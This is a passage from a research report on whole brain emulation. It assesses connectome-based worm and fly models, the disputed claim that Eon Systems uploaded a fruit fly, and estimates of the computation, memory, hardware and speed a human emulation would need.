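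Dalrymple's proposal includes a partial answer. Researchers can grow organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue, and record the activity of all the neurons in one while it is alive. They can then slice and scan the same organoid, build a model from the scan alone, and check whether the model reproduces the recorded activity. The comparison would expose errors neuron by neuron, even if nobody knew what the tissue was for. Sandberg suggested a similar test for the software. Researchers would produce fake brain tissue scans from an artificial network and check whether their methods could recover the original network.

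These tests are better for checking fast signalling than memory. An organoid performs no task and has no memories to test, and a model with enough adjustable values might fit a short recording without capturing the mechanisms that produced it. So Byrnes's objection is strongest for learning, where there is the least data to check a model against.

Byrnes's view also weakens the hope that emulation will let humans match AI. People who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build altered versions, perhaps with ten times as many neurons in the cortex or with different motives. He expects other brain-like AI to arrive at most a couple of years after the first uploads.

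### Worm models

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but no model reproduces everything the worm does. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is one of the most detailed. It links a model of the nervous system to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment and includes sensory feedback.

Peking University describes BAAIWorm as covering all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The version in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) has 136 neurons, 14 families of ion channel and 1,901 connections between neurons, of which 786 are gap junctions. A wiring diagram does not give the strengths of those connections, so modellers have to estimate them. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the worm's whole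 nervous system.

Researchers used the 136-neuron version to control a robot. They kept the worm's synapses fixed and trained one network to turn camera images into signals for 15 sensory neurons, and another to turn the voltages of 80 motor neurons into robot movements. The output network also received information from the camera. Worms don't operate robots, so the skill must have come from the training. A network with a real animal's wiring can therefore produce impressive behaviour that reveals little about the animal.

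### A model of fly feeding and grooming

The fruit fly provides better evidence, because one team tested its model's predictions on living flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly's brain. Every model neuron works the same way. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls as signals arrive, leaks back towards rest, and triggers a spike at −45 millivolts. One neuron's effect on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them, and software predicted from images of the brain which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The team adjusted only one value, the strength shared by all synapses, and took the rest from earlier work.

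They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in all of the simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths.

For a larger test, the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 types did not cause extension in real flies, so always answering "no" would have scored 87% (calculated here from the team's counts). Across all 164 predictions tested, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

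Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this too.

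The model missed the role of a neuron called Phantom in feeding, probably because all its neurons are silent until something activates them. Switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself therefore has no effect in the model, whereas in a living brain it could quiet a cell that was inhibiting another. The model also failed on Usnea, a neuron that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which the model does not include. Gap junctions, hunger and the shapes of neurons are missing as well.

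Shiu and colleagues showed that a model built from wiring and a guess about which neurons excite and which inhibit can predict much of what happens in two reflex-like circuits. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, about 0.4% of the model. None of the tests involved learning, and the model has no rule for changing its synapses.

### The fly in a virtual body

Eon Systems used this model as the brain of the virtual fly in its March 2026 video. The company added an existing model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain model and read a few of its output neurons. One cell type set the walking speed, two others steered, and MN9 triggered feeding. The company's staff chose by hand how these few neurons would affect the body. A living fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry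 commands down from the brain. The company described the flickering visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative".

Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, presented the result much more boldly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", and wrote that a good human upload could run faster than real time and keep up with AI. Eon's technical account contains no measurement of behavioural accuracy. The figure probably comes from the 91% that Shiu and colleagues reported for their predictions, which were mostly about what individual neuron types do. Andregg did acknowledge that the fly could not form long-term memories.

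Neuroscientists objected strongly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. An essay called *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 neurons in a fly's nerve cord that turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The essay argues that the video would have looked much the same if Eon had replaced the brain model with a script of three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

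Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system to a virtual fly's body, trained a network to translate between them, and got the fly to walk with a worm's brain. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

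The Transmitter says that Eon trained its system by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but Eon says the system imitated real flies. Either way, the leg movements came from outside the connectome.

Brunton's experiment does not show that wiring is unimportant. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning to make a virtual fly move, with a controller built from the fly connectome. It learned from fewer examples than the other networks they tried, so the wiring seems to be a good starting point for learning to move like a fly. But once training has adjusted a network, its success no longer shows that the original brain worked that way. Minnick and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their odour-tracking experiment by not tuning their model neurons.

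The Carboncopies Foundation wants a stricter test, in which a model's neurons must fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's, even when the fly is doing nothing in particular. For example, a group of neurons in a living fly acts as a compass, and an emulation should have a working compass too.

### The complete male nervous system

In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of an adult male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June.

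The male fly map records structure, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how its strength changes. Even the structure is unfinished. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investment fund's summary of the research, reports 124.2 million connections and says researchers have proofread the neurons at both ends of only 40.1% of them.

Within days, programmers were training the network to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. As with the worm and the robot, the fly had never learned the task, so any skill the network shows comes from its training.

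Human emulations might need less detail per neuron than emulations of these small animals. A commenter on the essay about Eon argues that every neuron in a worm has its own function, while neurons in a large brain are more interchangeable and the pattern of connections matters more. Artificial networks also keep working after engineers delete some connections or round off their numbers. Another commenter replies that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a kind of receptor causes the same error everywhere. For example, a tiny dose of LSD drastically changes a person's thinking without rewiring the brain.

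Experiments on small animals could help settle this and could also test memory directly. A participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan suggested uploading a worm and checking whether the upload remembers foraging patterns the worm had learned. None of the worm and fly models described here has passed such a test.

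## The computation and memory a faithful emulation needs

Nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out, or therefore how large a computer it needs. To make an estimate, researchers have to assume a level of detail, count the brain's parts at that level, and multiply by the computation each part needs. They usually give the result in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The figures in this section are for one human brain running at human speed.

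### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom made this calculation for most of their fidelity levels. At level 5, for example, they divided the brain into 10^15 compartments, short stretches of neuron that each have their own voltage. They assumed that each compartment is updated 10,000 times a second and that each update takes 1,000 operations, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. They then extended past price trends to estimate the year when $1 million would buy enough processing power or memory. They gave two dates for processing, an earlier one based on supercomputer trends and a later one based on ordinary computers.

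| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Processing for $1 million | Memory | Memory for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 | 0.05 petabytes | 2008 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 | 8 petabytes | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels inside neurons | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 | 10 petabytes | 2019 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 | 1,000 petabytes | 2029 |
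| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 | 10,000 petabytes | 2034 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 | 100,000 petabytes | 2038 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 | 1 million petabytes | 2043 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 | 3.1 × 10^11 petabytes | 2069 |

A project with $1 billion could have the memory about 14 years sooner. It could have the processing power 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years sooner on the other trend. Simulating a body and convincing surroundings would add at most about a thousandth to the computation needed for level 4.

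AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the levels that the roadmap's workshop participants found most plausible. The highest is ten million times the lowest, and even the lowest, for level 4, may be wrong by a factor of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noticed that the roadmap's usual method gives 10^19 FLOP/s for that level, by multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second.

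Several of the table's dates have passed. According to the table, $1 million should have bought enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and, on the supercomputer trend, enough processing power for level 4. Processing power fell short of that projection. In 2020 a V100, then a common AI chip, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1 million bought at most 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the estimated requirement for level 4.

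The mistake seems to be in the table's starting point. Its supercomputer dates assume that $1 million bought 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but the roadmap's appendix lists the machine that reached that speed at about $100 million. Correcting this, at the roadmap's rate of improvement of tenfold every 3.7 years, moves level 4 to about 2026 and level 5 to about 2040 (dates calculated for this report). The corrected trend is within a factor of two of the V100's price in 2020.

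The memory forecast was less accurate. El Capitan, a supercomputer of a class that typically costs $600 million, has 5.4 petabytes of memory, less than the roadmap predicted $1 million would buy in 2019. El Capitan's memory is especially fast and expensive, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

Hardware good enough for level 3 has been affordable for years, but nobody has produced an emulation with it, so either that level is too coarse or the data are missing. The worm *C. elegans* is a clearer case. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern graphics chip could run a fairly detailed model of its nervous system, so computing power has not been the obstacle to emulating the worm.

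### Two models of a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated how much computation and memory two models would need, offering them as reference points and not as predictions of what will be enough. The simpler model, like Shiu and colleagues' fly model, uses point neurons, which have a single voltage and no shape. Each synapse produces a current that rises and fades after a spike.

In the more detailed model, every neuron has five compartments, each with its own ion channels described by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. This lets a signal on one branch of the neuron affect the others. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which spikes use up a synapse's limited supply of transmitter and the supply recovers over time. Neither this model nor the simpler one includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glia, so both are frozen emulations.

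The cost of the detailed model follows from figures in the 2025 report's data tables, as quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses

The AI model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendix on computing, so its numbers need checking, but the neuron and synapse figures are reasonable. The neuron figure is equivalent to 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that Hodgkin–Huxley equations take between a few hundred and well over a thousand. The synapse figure is eight operations per 0.1-millisecond step, which is plausible for a model with three changing quantities.

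Simplifying the neurons would save little. Point neurons need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But a computer that performed just one operation per synapse at every step would still need 1.7 × 10^18. (Both totals are calculated here.)

The detailed model is also much coarser than the roadmap's level 5, although both track voltages and ion channels. It uses five compartments per neuron, while Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000, which is the main reason their figure is about 700 times higher.

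### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Most of the 1.4 × 10^19 operations accomplish nothing. The computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but a typical synapse receives a spike only about once a second and recovers in between.

That recovery follows a simple curve, so the computer can skip it. Let x be the share of a synapse's transmitter that is ready for use, and τ the time constant of its recovery. If no spike arrives for a time Δ, then

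x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) e^(−Δ/τ)

Suppose a spike leaves x at 0.5 and τ is half a second. One second later, x is 1 − 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.93. A program that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds needs 10,000 updates to reach that value, while an event-driven program calculates it once, when the next spike arrives.

The memo counts about 100 operations for each such event, including three exponentials and the work of finding the target neuron. At one spike a second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10^16. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10^17, because Hodgkin–Huxley voltages change continuously and the program has to keep calculating them. The total falls by a factor of about 44, to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and neurons account for about 95% of it.

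Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses reduce the total computation by "several orders of magnitude" even with five-compartment neurons. Their own figure for the computation per neuron, if correct, rules this out for the human brain, because the neurons would limit the saving to a factor of about 47 even if the synapses needed no computation. The memo gives a range of 10 to 50 for this factor, mainly because nobody has measured how much delay and extra work is involved in sending spikes between thousands of chips.

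### Why ordinary AI chips suit the work badly

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain with Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100s. They give its theoretical speed as 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times the 1.4 × 10^19 that the detailed model needs when every synapse updates at every step. But that figure is for tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and a brain simulation can't use them. An H100's general-purpose circuits reach about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, or twice that with 16-bit numbers. Even with 16-bit numbers, the whole cluster would fall slightly short of what the detailed model needs.

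Tensor cores work well for neural networks because a chip can fetch a block of weights from memory once and use it many times. A brain model doesn't allow this reuse, because each time a neuron fires, the chip has to fetch the values of about 2,000 synapses from scattered places in memory, do a little arithmetic on each, and write them back.

An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so it must perform 22 operations on every byte it reads to keep its general-purpose circuits busy. Simulating a synapse that updates at every step takes only half an operation per byte (8 operations on 16 bytes), so the circuits would be idle about 98% of the time, waiting for data.

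The next table shows how many H100s the detailed model would need to meet each requirement separately, assuming 32-bit numbers and one spike a second. The event-driven figures for processing and memory speed are calculated here from the memo's inputs.

| Requirement | Updating at every step | Updating on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading and writing memory fast enough | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |
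| Holding every synapse in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |

Event-driven updating reduces the first two requirements but not the third. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but its state must still be stored where the chip can access it when a spike arrives. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, about 34,000 times the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

Memory speed could still limit the emulation when updates are event-driven, although the memo concludes that it stops mattering. Scattered access typically achieves only 10–30% of a chip's top memory speed. By the memo's own figures, the model would need 36,000 chips at the bottom of that range, slightly more than it needs to hold the synapses. If neurons averaged three spikes a second, it could need more than 100,000. Carlsmith thinks a rate between 0.1 and 1 is more likely, partly because of an estimate that 1.8 spikes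 per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain uses. At the rates he favors, memory capacity is usually the limit, as the memo says.

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. An emulation could not save memory this way, even by running slowly, because its connections come from a particular person's brain and no formula will regenerate them.

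Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation of 2024 saved memory differently, by giving each neuron only 1,000 connections on average, or 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum, and by estimating the wiring from brain scans that blur thousands of neurons together. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips with 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in all, about a twelfth of what the detailed model needs. Even with these simplifications, it ran at least 65 times slower than a brain.

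Computers' processing speed has grown faster than their memory. Between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold. Peak processing speed has improved threefold every two years, but memory speed has improved only 1.6-fold and the connections between chips 1.4-fold. An emulation would therefore have gained less from these improvements than an AI system that does more arithmetic on each number it reads.

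Neuromorphic computers, which keep memory beside the circuits that use it and compute only when spikes arrive, are a better match. One of the largest, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, can model 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. At those capacities, a human brain would require about 75 such machines for its neurons but more than 1,300 for its synapses. Neuromorphic hardware therefore has the same shortage of room for synapses.

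### From petabytes to H100s

The memo's overall estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, with a central figure of 20,000. An H100-equivalent is normally a unit of processing speed, but here it also includes 80 gigabytes of memory, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs.

This emulation can learn, unlike the model in the table. Learning adds little arithmetic, because most lasting changes at synapses happen over minutes or hours, so a program can calculate them infrequently. Rules that depend on the exact timing of spikes would need around 10^16 FLOP/s. A rule that tracks the calcium level inside every synapse might double the arithmetic for synapses, or more if it needs frequent updates. But each synapse must also store its recent history, which doubles its memory from 16 to 32 bytes. This brings the total to about 5.4 petabytes, the memory of 68,000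 H100s. These estimates assume that existing models of plasticity are right.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the memory needed to 3.5 petabytes, or about 44,000 chips, by the memo's estimate. But the plasticity values may need their full precision, according to the memo, because small changes have to accumulate over a long time. In that case the total is 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips, so the figure of 40,000, which was meant to be pessimistic, is too low.

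The lower figures depend on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses. A few synapses are very strong and many are weak, so deleting most of them might not change a model's activity much. According to the memo, pruning 50–90% of synapses could cut memory by a factor of 2 to 10, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Getting from 3.5 petabytes to the central case of 2 would require deleting about 43% of a person's synapses, and getting to the optimistic case of 1 petabyte would require deleting 71%.

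Pruning weak synapses may be acceptable for a generic emulation. In a personality-preserving one, those synapses might include traces of things the person rarely thinks about, and an emulation that learns might need to strengthen them later. The figure of 20,000 chips applies to a faithful copy of a particular person only if pruning does no harm.

The appendix also counts the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice, so its central case puts the processing requirement at 5,000 H100s instead of about 9,000. The error doesn't change the result, because memory still requires more chips than that.

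On paper, El Capitan could hold one emulation that learns, since it has 5.4 petabytes of memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It is less clear whether its chips could exchange spikes quickly enough, because they all have to finish each step before any can begin the next. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the computing needed to fit the model to data beforehand, so none of these estimates includes it.

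### The fidelity overhead

The fidelity overhead is the cost of imitating the brain's biology divided by the cost of doing the same cognitive work some other way.

Computer chips show how large such an overhead can be. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has roughly 3,000 transistors. A program that imitated the circuit by updating each transistor once would get the right answer, but it would use at least 3,000 operations to do what a processor can do in one, which is wasteful if only the product is needed.

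Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to estimate the bottom half of this fraction. He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 operations per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

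One operation per spike is enough if all that matters is how much the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. A hundred operations can also cover the time course of the signal and some further complications. Computing when neurons fire fits the same range, if each of 10^11 neurons needs between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits too, but is less sure.

Carlsmith compared this with other estimates, some of them based on artificial systems that do part of the brain's work. An image-recognition network that classifies ten pictures a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If that corresponds to a small fraction of what the visual cortex does, scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina are higher, from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, though he trusts those figures less.

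Physics may set an upper limit on the computation needed. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, which would allow about 10^21 operations a second. The brain might compute in a way that erases fewer bits, so this doesn't prove the limit, but several of the experts found arguments of this kind convincing.

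Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

With event-driven updating, the memo's estimates for an emulation run from 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing by 10^15 gives a fidelity overhead of 300 to 1,000. Without event-driven updating it would be about 14,000. If the cost of the work could be anywhere in Carlsmith's range, the overhead of an event-driven emulation lies between 3 and 100,000. (These ratios are calculated here.)

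The difference may be greater when counted in chips. One H100 can supply 10^15 FLOP/s if the work suits its tensor cores; otherwise, about 15 are needed. An emulation needs at least 10,000 H100s because of its memory requirements. But Carlsmith did not estimate how much memory the brain's work requires, so the comparison is incomplete.

However, the main method behind the 10^15 FLOP/s estimate also models the brain neuron by neuron, only with simpler neurons than the 2025 report's detailed model. If those simpler neurons turn out to preserve a person's memories and character, an emulation could run on 10^15 FLOP/s too, and this part of the overhead would vanish. The remaining overhead would be whatever a system gains by not resembling a brain at all, which nobody can measure by studying brains. Training a neural network to copy an emulation's behaviour might capture some of that gain, but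 the network would no longer reproduce the biology.

### Too much detail or too little

The detailed model probably contains more than it needs. Synapses are noisy, and the studies Carlsmith reviews suggest that the strength of a synapse carries between a fraction of a bit and about 5 bits, while the model uses 32 bits for each value. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his findings, Carlsmith adds that neurons are often redundant, so modelling every one may be "overkill". Overall, he found the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones.

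Michael Andregg of Eon Systems made a similar case in a Foresight Institute talk, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023). He suggested that the task may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, and he considered connections between chips a major challenge. The simple fly model's success in predicting feeding and grooming slightly supports his view, although those behaviors are reflexes.

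But five compartments per neuron may be far too few. Zanichelli and colleagues report that highly detailed models could need hundreds. With 500, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and event-driven updating would not help because it saves work only at synapses. Processing would again become the limit, requiring about 440,000 H100s. Carlsmith cites a study that trained a deep neural network to reproduce a single cortical neuron's behaviour. The network was so large that using one for every neuron in the brain might take 10^21 FLOP/s.

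Carlsmith expects the biology that both models omit to add little computation. Neuromodulators and glia mostly act more slowly and less precisely than synapses, so a program could update them less often and in larger regions. But if an emulation had to track the concentrations of a hundred chemicals in every small part of every neuron, as at the roadmap's level 6, it would need 1,000 petabytes of memory, as much as 12.5 million H100s have.

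The arguments that an emulation needs less detail mostly concern how neurons respond from one moment to the next, and are weaker for learning. So a frozen emulation, which doesn't learn, might need much less computation and memory than the detailed model, while one that learns as the original person did might need more.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a way to find out how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small piece of brain, then remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model's behaviour changed. They could begin now with fast signalling, but to study learning they would first need a detailed model that learns correctly.

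## How fast an emulation could run

An emulation's speed factor is simulated time divided by clock time. At a speed factor of 10, an emulation lives through ten hours per clock hour. At 1/120, it takes five days to live through one hour. Estimates for emulated humans range from roughly human speed to a million times faster, but human-scale simulations with published speeds run far slower than a brain.

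### The case for a million times human speed

Hanson argues for the top of that range in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, by comparing neurons with electronics. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and through circuit boards at about half the speed of light. If signal travel time limits a brain's speed, hardware the size of a brain could run one million to 300 million times faster.

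The other comparison is of computing speed. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. An emulation would need many circuit cycles to compute whether a neuron fires. If 10,000 are enough, it would run a million times faster than the brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough, because quite complex programs can finish in 10,000 cycles when their parts run in parallel.

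Existing computers fall far short of these assumptions. The graphics chips in the largest simulation with a published speed run at 1.1 billion cycles a second, so 20 milliseconds is 22 million cycles, and 10,000 cycles per firing would give a speedup of 2,200. Size matters too. The fastest nerve fibres would cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. A signal at half the speed of light crosses a 100-metre data centre in 0.67 microseconds, only about 1,900 times faster. (Both speedups are calculated here.)

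Hanson's calculation also amounts to giving every neuron its own processor. The 2026 memo that estimated 20,000 H100 chips per emulation puts 4.3 million neurons on each chip. One processor per neuron would take far more hardware, so the argument depends on how much the hardware for that speed would cost.

### What speed would cost

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He reasons that brains work in parallel, so an operator could speed up an emulation by dividing it among more processors. With ten times as much hardware, an emulation would finish an hour's thinking in six minutes, and somebody else could then rent the machines, so an hour of thought would cost the same at any speed in that range. Employers could therefore choose whatever speed suited the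 job, and Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical.

One objection is that fast chips use disproportionate amounts of energy. A higher clock rate usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy per operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage. If doubling the clock rate meant doubling the voltage, each operation would take four times the energy and the chip would draw eight times the power. Using more chips instead avoids this penalty but requires the chips to exchange more data.

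Hanson grants that energy and cooling could lower the "top cheap" speed, above which cost rises faster than speed. He also expects emulations to use reversible hardware, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. But reversible circuits save energy by switching gradually, so an emulation could not have both the fastest switching and the lowest energy use.

An emulation needs the same amount of memory at any speed. Doubling its speed doubles only the computing power it needs, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed worth buying. From the prices and brain estimates of the time, he put it at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. An emulation running at the middle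 estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

On AI chips, memory becomes the main cost at a far higher speed than in Hanson's result. The detailed brain model needs about 34,000 H100s to hold its synapses but only 5,000 for its arithmetic, so running it at half speed would save nothing. Running it at twice human speed would need no extra chips for arithmetic or storage, and would halve the cost of each hour of thought. Fixed memory costs therefore favor running emulations fast, at least until another resource becomes the limit. Hanson's speed is lower partly because a very slow emulation could keep its state on cheap disks.

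### Fitting each step into microseconds

A detailed brain model usually advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and each step depends on the one before. To run at N times human speed, the computer must finish each step in 100/N microseconds. In that time it must do all the arithmetic, read and write the synapses that received spikes, and pass new spikes between chips.

The 2026 memo applies this to its 20,000 chips. Each of the 4.3 million neurons on a chip needs 345 operations per step, and the chip can perform about 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic for one step takes about 11 microseconds. A step lasts 20 microseconds at five times human speed, which leaves 9 microseconds for everything else, but at ten times human speed it lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic. The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about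 five times human speed.

Even that seems too high for 20,000 chips, because the memo leaves out the time needed to access synapses in memory. It counts 64 bytes of memory traffic each time a spike arrives at a synapse. If scattered access runs at 10–30% of top memory speed, each neuron spikes once per second, and 43% of the synapses are pruned to fit the brain into 20,000 chips, that traffic would take 35 to 100 microseconds per step. The emulation would then run at one to three times human speed. This correction is calculated here from the memo's figures. Programmers could recover some of the lost speed by putting closely connected neurons on the same chip, so that it could read many neighbouring synapses together.

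Using more chips would reduce the time spent on both arithmetic and memory traffic, since each chip would simulate fewer neurons. With ten times as many chips, both would take a tenth of the time. But a message between chips would take as long as before, so communication delay would eventually limit the emulation's speed.

In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) compared how fast different kinds of hardware have simulated one small piece of cortex. They point out that at 100 times human speed, each simulation step lasts one microsecond. A message takes about 5 microseconds on an older InfiniBand network, a common type in supercomputers, and about 0.5 microseconds on a modern one. Graphics chips add a further delay because the processor must launch several small programs in every step. One widely used simulator launches four, each taking at least 2.5 microseconds,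 which limits it to about ten times human speed however few neurons each chip simulates.

Better networks can't remove the delay entirely. At a thousand times human speed, a step lasts 0.1 microseconds, and a signal at half the speed of light travels 15 metres in that time. At a million times human speed, the signal travels 1.5 centimetres per step.

### Do all the chips have to wait for each other?

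The memo assumes that every chip must synchronise with all the others at every step. The biology does not require this. A spike takes time to travel along a fibre and cross a synapse, so the chip simulating the receiving neuron does not need the spike data immediately. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips were one millisecond, every chip could compute ten steps before it needed data from the others.

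Existing simulators already use this slack. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) describes one in which the shortest delay in the network sets the interval between exchanges. Within that interval, each neuron updates independently.

If each step needs W microseconds of work on every chip, each exchange takes L microseconds, and the chips exchange spikes every k steps, then the highest possible speed is

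N = 100 / (W + L/k)

The memo's assumption is that k = 1. The next table compares this with k = 10, taking L as 5 microseconds. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, and an exchange between thousands of machines needs several hops, plus time to pack and sort the spikes. W starts at 35 microseconds for 20,000 chips, the favourable end of the memory estimate, and shrinks as the number of chips grows. (All speeds are calculated here.)

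| Chips | Work per step | Speed if chips exchange every 0.1 ms | Speed if chips exchange every 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 35 microseconds | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 200,000 | 3.5 microseconds | 12 | 25 |
| 2 million | 0.35 microseconds | 19 | 118 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 200 |

The memo's assumption makes hardly any difference with 20,000 chips, where memory is the bottleneck. With millions of chips, dropping it raises the maximum speed from 20 to 200 times human speed.

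It is less clear whether an emulation could wait a whole millisecond. In the small cortex model that Senk and colleagues study, and in a larger model of macaque cortex, the shortest delay is a single step, so the simulator gains nothing. In Feng and colleagues' model of the human brain, delays average 75.7 steps but range from 1 to 354. The shortest may be an artefact, since the team drew the delays from a normal distribution instead of measuring them. Gap junctions are a more serious problem because these electrical connections act almost instantly.

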